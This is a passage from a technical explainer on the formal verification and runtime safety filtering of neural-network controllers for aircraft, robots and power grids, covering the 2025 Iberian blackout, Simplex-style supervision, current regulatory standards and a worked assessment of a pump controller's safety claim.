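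POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed. Power oscillated across the grid twice in the half hour before the collapse. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised voltages. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Many absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less as the voltage was rising. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts. The grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts elsewhere within the next two seconds. Each loss removed more reactive power absorption and raised the voltage further. Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19.

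The table compares assumptions that a proof might have relied on with what happened, according to POWER and pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026).

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Generators supply or absorb the reactive power requested | Several conventional generators provided less than 75 percent of it at critical moments |
| Plants respond to the voltage | Many renewable plants kept a fixed ratio of reactive to active power |
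| Plants stay connected up to the specified voltage | Many disconnected earlier, some because of protection set below regulatory limits |
| The layout of the grid stays fixed | Operators reconnected lines, which raised the voltage |
| The model includes all important devices | Distribution operators had no production data for generators below 1 megawatt |

Engineers could easily have allowed for some of these failures. If the inverter in the feeder example delivers only 75 percent of its command, the factor on the short feeder falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The voltage still settles, at 3.4 percent above nominal instead of 3.1 percent. Engineers could verify the controller for every delivery rate down to a stated minimum.

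The cascade is harder to include because it breaks the assumption that disturbances have fixed bounds and do not depend on the state. Suppose two plants each lower the voltage by 0.03 and together hold it at 1.07. One disconnects at 1.10 and the other at 1.12. An outside disturbance of 0.035 raises the voltage to 1.105, so the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 1.135. The second plant then disconnects, and the voltage reaches 1.165. A proof that allowed for disturbances of up to 0.035 but left out the protection settings would miss almost two-thirds of the rise.

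The grid model should therefore include the protection settings as voltage-dependent switches. Each plant with its own setting doubles the number of combinations of connected and disconnected plants. The alternative is to treat the loss of all these plants as a single disturbance, but Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation, and a bound that large might leave no safe set.

Han and colleagues cite the blackout as a reason for better stability analysis, but their transmission model could not reproduce it because it holds voltage magnitudes constant. A feeder-type model includes voltage but has no oscillations. A proof covering the whole sequence of events would need a model with both voltage changes and oscillations.

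Responsibility for the blackout remains in dispute. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reported that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denied any wrongdoing. ENTSO-E's president said that the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy. In June 2026 the head of Aelec, an association of Spanish electricity companies, blamed Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Synchronous generators are large machines that rotate in step with the grid and can help hold its voltage. Whoever is right, a safety proof would have needed an explicit assumption about how many of these generators were running and where.

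Several owners of generating plants had no fault records, and two inverter manufacturers voluntarily supplied data, but only in aggregate. After investigating for almost eleven months, the panel could not determine why some of the generators had disconnected, so no engineer could have modelled those disconnections reliably in advance.

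## Supervising the controller when no proof is available

No verifier can analyse a vision-language-action policy with billions of parameters, and many of the much smaller networks in the earlier studies failed their checks. Engineers can still use these controllers if they add a safety filter, which checks each command just before the machine carries it out. The filter applies the containment check only to the current state and overrides the command if the next state would fall outside the safe set.

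The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a filter already in service, supervises human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved an F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same calculation would work with a neural network at the controls, because it uses only the aircraft's motion and the terrain.

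### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* combines an unverified controller with a simpler backup controller and decision logic that switches between them. It dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup need not match the learned controller's abilities. A delivery robot's backup, for example, might only be able to stop the robot.

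If engineers have computed a safe set S beforehand, each control step runs as follows:

1. The learned controller reads the state x and issues a command u.
2. The decision logic uses the plant model to compute the next state f(x, u, d) for every allowed disturbance d.
3. If all these states lie in S, the machine carries out u.
4. If any of them lies outside S, the machine carries out the backup controller's command.

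Suppose the cart is 6 metres from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, and the network commands neither brake nor throttle. On the steepest slope, the cart would next be 1.8 metres from the wall, moving at 4.4 m/s. The safe set requires v² ≤ 3.2g, where g is the distance to the wall, but v² would be 19.4 and 3.2g only 5.8. The backup controller therefore brakes fully, and the cart slows to 2.4 m/s with 2.8 metres left, which keeps it in the set.

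The safety proof is again an induction and does not depend on the network's weights. However, S must be invariant under the backup controller, not just controlled invariant.

For a plant with many states, engineers often can't compute S in advance. The decision logic can instead simulate the backup controller from the next state. It accepts the learned controller's command if the simulated machine avoids every accident and ends in a small set of states where it can stay, such as those at rest. Auto GCAS works this way, and so does the safety layer that plans a braking movement for a robot arm. A longer simulation can show that more states are safe, but it is more sensitive to noise and model errors.

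Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to verify the backup controller as well as the learned one. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the learned controller's command. If the decision logic can show that the sequence is safe for all future time, the machine carries out the first command and the logic stores the rest. If the check fails or takes too long, the machine continues with the previously stored sequence, which has already passed the check.

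Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, if it starts with a safe sequence and the decision logic accepts only safe ones. They tested the method on 15 simulated F-16s flying across a circle. Two aircraft collided when neural networks flew them without the checks, but all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with the checks in place.

### The least change to the command

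A Simplex backup for the cart brakes fully even when gentle braking would be enough. An optimisation-based filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the network's command u_N:

minimise ‖u − u_N‖² over all u in U, subject to aᵢ(x)u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i

Here U is the set of allowed commands, and each inequality comes from a barrier function or a face of the safe set. If u_N satisfies every inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter's optimisation problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that a computer can solve quickly.

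In the driving studies, the model is linear and the safe set is a polytope. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* notes that the safe pairs of state and command then form a polytope as well. For a face pᵢ·x ≤ qᵢ of the safe set, the command must satisfy

(pᵢB)u ≤ qᵢ − (pᵢA)x − max over d of (pᵢE)d

Engineers can compute pᵢB, pᵢA and the last term in advance. With three states and one input, this leaves four multiplications per inequality. The largest safe set for cruise control has 546 inequalities, so one check takes

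546 × 4 = 2,184 multiplications

A processor that performs 100 million multiplications a second would need about 22 microseconds, while the cruise controller issues a command only every 0.2 seconds. With a single input, each inequality sets an upper or lower limit on the command, so the filter can move the command to the nearest permitted value without a solver.

In the earlier example, a car travels at 20 m/s, 16.4 metres behind a lead car at 18 m/s. If the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter must change it to −0.22 m/s² to meet the 0.8-second headway limit, whereas a Simplex backup that always brakes fully would command −4 m/s².

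The gentler correction can require harder braking later. If the lead car brakes at 2 m/s², the car is exactly at the headway limit after one step. The filter must then command at least 2.84 m/s² of braking to allow for further braking by the lead car.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) uses a network to estimate how much future intervention each command will require. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, the filter's mean intervention effort was about half that of a conventional filter. The original safety constraints still apply, so a poor estimate can remove this benefit but does not make the filter unsafe.

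### What engineers still have to prove

The safe set must be defined as carefully as in an offline proof. If it contains a state from which no command is safe, the optimisation has no solution in that state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore calls for a fallback when the optimisation fails. One of the filters around π0.5 lacks such a fallback.

In the original Simplex design, engineers also have to verify the backup controller, which is usually much easier than verifying the network.

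The decision logic has to determine when to return control to the network. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional backup keeps control permanently. Their design returns control to the network and retrains it while the machine is running. If control returns too soon, the machine may alternate between accelerating and braking, which wears out the actuators. Hobbs and colleagues describe *latched* filters, which keep the backup in charge until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

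The proof must also include the time from detection to action. Suppose the cart's brake takes half a second to respond, and until then the cart continues at full throttle down the steepest slope. From 4 m/s, it covers 2.2 metres and speeds up to 4.7 m/s before it starts to brake. It then needs another 6.9 metres to stop, so the total is 9.1 metres instead of 5. A filter that uses the 5-metre limit would detect the danger correctly but still let the cart hit the wall.

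### How often filters intervene

In *Case Study* (2024), Yang, Zhan and colleagues simulated a Turtlebot with a learned controller that had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The network had learned to make a left turn from 100 recorded runs without obstacles, and the researchers then put obstacles in the robot's path. Every 0.2 seconds, a verification tool called POLAR-Express computed a region containing all the positions the robot could reach over the next few steps under the network's control. If the region included an obstacle, a conventional controller steered the robot around it.

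The conventional controller was in charge for 27 percent of the run with a horizon of 10 steps and 32.5 percent with a horizon of 30. The reported times imply that the run took about 78 seconds with 10 steps and 89 with 30, or 15 percent longer. The 30-step checks also ran less often because each took more time to compute, so a longer horizon can delay the response to a new obstacle.

The safety of this design depends on whether the conventional controller can still avoid an obstacle that the network would hit. Yang and colleagues assume that it always can, but the tool checks only whether the network would hit something. They also warn that the conventional controller might leave the robot in a state from which the network cannot recover.

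A learned controller may perform worse if it did not train with the filter that later corrects it. *FAITH* (2026) trained a policy without letting the filter change the robot's motion. The policy earned less task reward because it had not adapted to the filter. Safety also fell slightly. The filter was learned too, and *FAITH* suggests that the policy's frequent unsafe actions made the filter harder to train.

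A filter can intervene without reducing performance, as those around π0.5 showed, but people may disable one that intervenes unnecessarily. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". A pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt it was time. Based on these flights, they classed an intervention as a nuisance if it came more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

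### What each machine can fall back on

A filter is useful only if the machine has a safe alternative to the learned controller's command.

| Machine | Possible fallback | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot | Brake and hold position | Contact with a person, or a load that may fall |
| Drone | Land at the nearest emergency site | No site within range |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Fly a circle in clear airspace | Terrain, other aircraft or lack of fuel |
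| Spacecraft near another | Coast around it at a safe distance | Too little thrust or fuel to reach the required path |
| Power grid | Switch to a conventional controller that keeps supplying power | Too little reserve capacity |

An aircraft's fallback must be a manoeuvre it can fly from its current speed and height. The F-16's ground-avoidance system uses a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine. Engineers can verify such a short list in advance, and pilots can learn what to expect.

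A spacecraft can sometimes coast safely with its thrusters off. In the docking equations, x is the distance from the target away from the Earth and y is the distance along the orbit. If the speeds satisfy

ẋ = ny/2 and ẏ = −2nx

the spacecraft follows an ellipse around the target that is twice as long as it is wide. To stay at least 500 metres away on the orbit used in the docking study, it needs a speed of between 0.51 and 1.03 m/s, depending on its position. After that it needs no further thrust in the model, although small disturbances would eventually push a real spacecraft off this path.

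Disconnecting equipment is a poor general fallback for a grid, because supply still has to match demand. Suppose four inverters, each with a capacity of 30 megawatts, share a load of 100 megawatts equally, so each supplies 25. If a filter disconnects one, the other three each have to supply 33.3 megawatts, which exceeds their capacity. If their filters then disconnect them too, the supply fails completely. A safer fallback would keep each inverter connected under a simple controller, and the proof would have to cover many inverters switching to it at once.

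*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested Simplex on a detailed model of a microgrid with several kinds of energy source. The decision logic switched from a neural controller to a baseline controller only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. The microgrid stayed within its specified limits even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs. The study leaves networks of several microgrids to future work.

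### Whether supervision makes network verification unnecessary

One argument for relying on supervision is that a filter can use the same safe set and plant model as an offline proof. If the model is right and the filter works, the machine stays in the set even if the network would have failed the containment check. Hobbs and colleagues add that the filter's proof, like that of the robot arm's safety layer, does not depend on the network's size or training.

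Critics object that a filter often shares the controller's sensors and model. If a distance sensor reads one metre too high, the network may drive too close to an obstacle and the filter may approve the command. This seriously weakens any claim that the filter is an independent safeguard, but it is a weaker argument for verifying the network instead, because the offline proof relies on the same measurements and model. The remedy is to give the filter its own sensors where possible and monitor them for faults.

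Filters may also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. With separate filters, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the airspace boundary in doing so. A single filter that considers both limits could choose a better manoeuvre, but it takes more time and money to develop. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* keeps the components separate and connects them through assume-guarantee contracts. Verifying the network against each limit separately would not resolve the conflict, because the aircraft still needs a safe set that respects both limits.

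The stronger argument for checking the network is that a filter can hide how unsafe the network is. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) points out that a machine may record no violations even though its network keeps issuing unsafe commands. It proposes counting violations before and after the filter, and testing the network with the filter switched off.

These counts matter because filters can fail. Hobbs and colleagues give the reliability of Auto GCAS as 98 percent. If that means it fails in 2 percent of the cases where an aircraft needs it, and if these failures are independent of the controller's mistakes, the accident rate is 0.02 times the rate of dangerous commands. Commercial aviation limits catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. To meet that limit with such a filter, the controller could issue a command that would cause a crash only once in

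0.02 × 10⁹ = 20 million hours

A better filter would relax this requirement, but if the controller needed correction every hour, the filter would have to be almost perfect. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present run-time supervision as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for having any confidence in the main controller.

They also advise against a filter when a simple controller is good enough or when engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. A filter adds cost, components that can fail and openings for a cyberattack. An offline proof may therefore be better for a small network in a plant with few states. For a large policy, engineers must rely on the filter, but they can still measure how often it intervenes.

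Engineers can also combine verification with a runtime filter. If a verifier proves that the containment check holds for part of the safe set, a filter that uses the same model and disturbance bounds will accept every command the network issues there. Engineers can then focus retraining and testing on the remaining states, where the filter may have to intervene.

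## What an assessor should ask for

As of October 2026, none of the main approval documents for aircraft, robots or power grids requires a formal proof for a learned controller. Some accept a proof as evidence or recommend formal methods in general terms, and several keep neural networks out of the functions that prevent accidents. So a supplier who claims that a controller is verified has usually decided alone what to prove, and the assessor has to find out what that was.

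### Aviation

Conventional software assurance fails on a neural network because a single test can achieve full code coverage. Aviation's software standard expects tests to exercise every part of the code, but almost any input exercises every neuron. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists this among several gaps that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are trying to close.

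The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a person or share a task with one. Developers must freeze the model before approval. The paper doesn't cover learning in service or reinforcement learning. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

A proof can count as evidence under this guidance. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, and found that these methods can support several of the concept paper's objectives, including robustness and intended behaviour. The project is not a precedent for a closed-loop proof, because the network only informs maintenance on the ground and does not control anything.

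EASA's next documents are still proposals. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. The comment period ended on 12 August. Formal rules are being developed separately. EASA (2026) published its first proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation.

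A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is also writing an assurance standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as it stood in August 2025. The first issue will cover only supervised learning that ends before deployment, and will stop at development assurance level C. These levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety.

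The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. The draft does cover formal methods, which the committee explained in a video announced in EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025).

These limits exclude most of the aircraft controllers that researchers have tried to verify. The ACAS Xu networks were trained to imitate a table, so they would meet the condition on supervised learning. But a network whose failure could cause two aircraft to collide would probably need a level above C. A controller that learned by trial and error would not meet the supervised learning condition, whatever its level.

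The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, and that initial approvals will cover only learned systems. The FAA's early test case was a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function has assurance level D, and the FAA agreed with Collins on what evidence would show compliance.

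The FAA also worries that the joint standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. It wants evidence of six characteristics of the trained model: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changed inputs, and completeness of the data. A verifier can bound sensitivity over a whole region, while expected error and confidence are statistical. Documenting all six would not by itself show that the closed loop stays in a safe set.

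The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* addresses machine learning because the existing certification specifications do not deal with it adequately.

### Industrial robots

ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. This edition incorporates earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, including the separation formula from the robot-arm example. The standard relies mainly on safety functions, such as a protective stop or a monitored speed limit, each of which must reach a stated reliability. It does not require a formal proof or provide a method for verifying a neural network.

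The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and addresses machine learning. An independent body must assess any component with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function. The regulation allows such behaviour if, among other conditions, the machine stays within its defined task and movement space and people can correct it at any time. The regulation does not mention formal proof, but a proof that an arm never leaves a given region would be good evidence for the first condition.

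The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" clearly covers a controller that keeps learning. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers a network that the manufacturer froze before sale, so the manufacturer should settle this with the assessment body early. The question matters less if a conventional safety layer supervises the network, because that layer then performs the safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to use one.

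### Power grids

Grid rules mostly specify how equipment must behave at its connection point. Under the European connection code for generators, Regulation 2016/631, owners demonstrate compliance through tests and simulations, and grid operators can demand simulation models of larger plants. The code has no special procedure for learned controllers and does not require formal proofs.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. A recital describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A controller that disconnects a power line to protect it would fit this description, but one that routinely sets voltages may not, even though its mistakes could contribute to a blackout.

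Providers of these grid components assess their own compliance, without review by an independent body. The components must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but the Act does not mention formal proof. It allows systems to keep learning in service if the provider limits the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later inputs.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to listed uses such as electricity supply from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

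### Standards that cross sectors

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many sector standards derive from it. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. The 2010 edition recommends formal proof for software at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at level 4. At level 2 and above, it advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults. It offers no procedure for verifying a learned controller.

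IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries. Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that the standard does not consider neural networks in *safety instrumented systems*, the separate systems that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. This gap affects CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because its engineers are exploring neural networks for cooling towers and other industrial equipment.

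Fink and colleagues report that two newer documents, ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI and ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. ISO/IEC 24029 addresses robustness, which is a narrower property than safety.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Formal proof | Learning in service |
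|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Possible evidence | Not covered |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due December 2026 | Addressed in the draft | Excluded |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Not required | Excluded from initial approvals |
| ISO 10218 | 2025 edition | Not required | No specific procedure |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Not mentioned | Allowed on conditions |
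| Generator connection code | In force | Not required | No specific procedure |
| AI Act, electricity supply | Duties from December 2027 | Not mentioned | Allowed on conditions |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition | Recommended from level 2 | No specific procedure |
| IEC 61511 | In force | No provision for networks | No provision for networks |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and 24029 | Published | Formal methods recommended | Neither grants approval |

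### When a proof expires

A proof applies to one network, running in one way, on one model of the plant. If the weights change, the old proof no longer applies, even if the developer planned the change. Regulators treat approval similarly, though less strictly. Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, a change to the computing platform requires an analysis of which objectives the developer has to meet again. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

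How much work engineers must repeat depends on what changed:

- New weights require a new containment check. Engineers can reuse a maximal controlled invariant set, but they may have to replace a set computed for the old network.
- A new processor, compiler or number format requires a bound on how far the new commands can differ from the verified ones.
- A new sensor, actuator or load can change the plant model and the disturbance bounds. Engineers then have to recompute the safe set and check the network against it.

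A controller that keeps learning can safely update only as often as it can be checked. The proof for the 30-neuron cruise controller took 35 minutes, so that network could not safely update itself every minute. A safety filter avoids this problem, but the aviation documents' restriction on learning in service still applies.

### Nine questions

The table lists questions to ask about any claim that a controller is verified, along with answers that call for a closer look. Such an answer does not by itself mean the claim is false.

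| Question | Answer that should worry the assessor |
|---|---|
| Which property did you prove? | "The network is robust", or any other statement about the network alone |
| Over which states? | Small regions around test points, with no comparison to recorded operation |
| With which plant model, and what data support it? | The simulator used for training, with only an average error |
| Which disturbance bounds? | "Normal conditions" |
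| For how long? | A number of steps that covers less time than the machine runs |
| Which network file, and which arithmetic? | A file that nobody has compared with the one on the machine |
| Which tool, and can someone else check its proof? | A tool that samples inputs, or one whose queries nobody kept |
| What happens outside the operating domain? | "The machine never goes there" |
| What triggers re-verification? | "A major software release" |

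An assessor should ask to see the requirement in plain language next to the query given to the verification tool, because the meaning can change between the two. In the procedure that Fink and colleagues draw from the newer standards, a safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer turns it into a specification, and a formal-methods expert encodes that for the tool. The meaning can shift at each step. In one of their examples, the requirement is that a cooling tower's fan can reach a certain range of speeds. The tool receives the opposite statement, that the fan speed always lies outside the range. If the tool reports a proof, the fan can never reach those speeds, and the requirement has failed.

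Data for the plant model should come from the physical machine. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes tests of the robotic arm for grasping space debris, in simulation and on a physical testbed. Hardware limitations interfered with some requirements that had seemed to hold in simulation. A plant model that agrees only with the simulator would not have shown these limitations.

### One claim, examined

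Suppose a supplier tells a factory, "Our pump controller is formally verified." The pump fills a cooling-water tank with a floor area of 10 square metres, and the water level must stay between 1 and 5 metres. Every 10 seconds, a neural network reads the level h and sets the pump's flow q, between 0 and 50 litres per second. The factory draws w litres per second. A surplus of one litre per second raises the level by 1 millimetre in 10 seconds, so in metres

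h⁺ = h + 0.001(q − w)

When the assessor asks for the property, the supplier explains that the network never commands more than 10 litres per second when the level is above 4.5 metres. This property applies only to the network. If the factory stops drawing water, the tank can still gain 10 millimetres per step, and it overflows after 50 steps, or just over eight minutes. The supplier then produces a second result, which shows that the level stays between 1 and 5 metres in the closed loop.

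That result covers starting levels from 2 to 4 metres, half of the permitted range. According to the factory's records, the tank is often at 1.5 metres on Monday mornings, after the weekend shutdown, and the result does not cover that level.

The plant model assumes that the pump delivers exactly the flow the network commands, and the supporting data come from a new pump. When the water level is 2 metres, the network commands 42 litres per second, but a worn pump that delivers 15 percent less supplies 35.7. If the factory draws 40 litres per second, the level falls by 4.3 millimetres per step, and the proof no longer shows where the level will stop falling.

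The disturbance bounds are 20 and 40 litres per second, the lowest and highest hourly averages from a year of records. Averages hide short peaks, so the assessor should ask for the raw measurements, though even these may miss rare events. If firefighting raises the demand to 60 litres per second, the tank loses at least 10 millimetres per step even at full pumping, so no controller can stop it from falling from 4 metres to 1 metre in 50 minutes at most.

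The analysis also covers only one hour. The computed range of levels at the end of that hour, 1.7 to 4.2 metres, is wider than the starting range, so the supplier cannot apply the same result to the next hour. A containment check on the range from 2 to 4 metres is better. The level changes by at most 4 centimetres per step, so it can leave the range only from near the two ends. The network must command at least 40 litres per second at 2 metres and at most 20 at 4 metres. It commands 42 and 18, and a verifier confirms that the levels in between are safe too. The claim now holds for unlimited time, with a margin of 2 litres per second at each end.

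The network file that the supplier verified uses 32-bit numbers and reads the level in metres, but the factory's controller uses 8-bit numbers and receives the level as a percentage. Rounding can shift the commands, and a wrong conversion from percent to metres could make every command wrong. Suppose the supplier checks the conversion and proves that the two versions' commands differ by at most 0.5 litres per second throughout the safe set. The deployed network then commands at least 41.5 litres per second at 2 metres. The pump must deliver at least 40/41.5 of that, or about 96.4 percent, so the worn pump is still excluded.

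The assessor can test the tool by running the query again with a demand of 60 litres per second. No controller can pass at that demand, so if the tool still reports a proof, the query or the tool is wrong. The assessor can also repeat the original proof with a second verifier, which takes little effort for a problem with one state and one disturbance.

Outside the verified range, the supplier relies on a float switch that cuts off the pump at 4.8 metres. The pump takes 20 seconds to run down and delivers at most 1,000 litres in that time, which raises the level to no more than 4.9 metres. As long as the switch works, it therefore prevents an overflow whatever the network does. If the switch is part of a safety instrumented system, IEC 61511 applies to it as usual. Nothing similar stops the tank from running too low.

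Finally, the supplier plans to repeat the verification only when it changes the software. The factory then adds a production line that raises the highest demand to 45 litres per second. The proof no longer applies, even though the network is unchanged, because the network commands only 42 litres per second when the level is 2 metres. The level can therefore fall by 3 millimetres in the next step and leave the safe set.

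After these answers, the supplier can defend the following claim for the original factory. This version of the network keeps the level between 2 and 4 metres indefinitely, from any starting level in that range, if:

- the factory draws between 20 and 40 litres per second
- the level sensor is accurate
- the pump delivers at least 96.4 percent of the commanded flow, and never more than the full amount

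The factory has to monitor these conditions and needs other arrangements for Monday mornings, worn pumps and fires.
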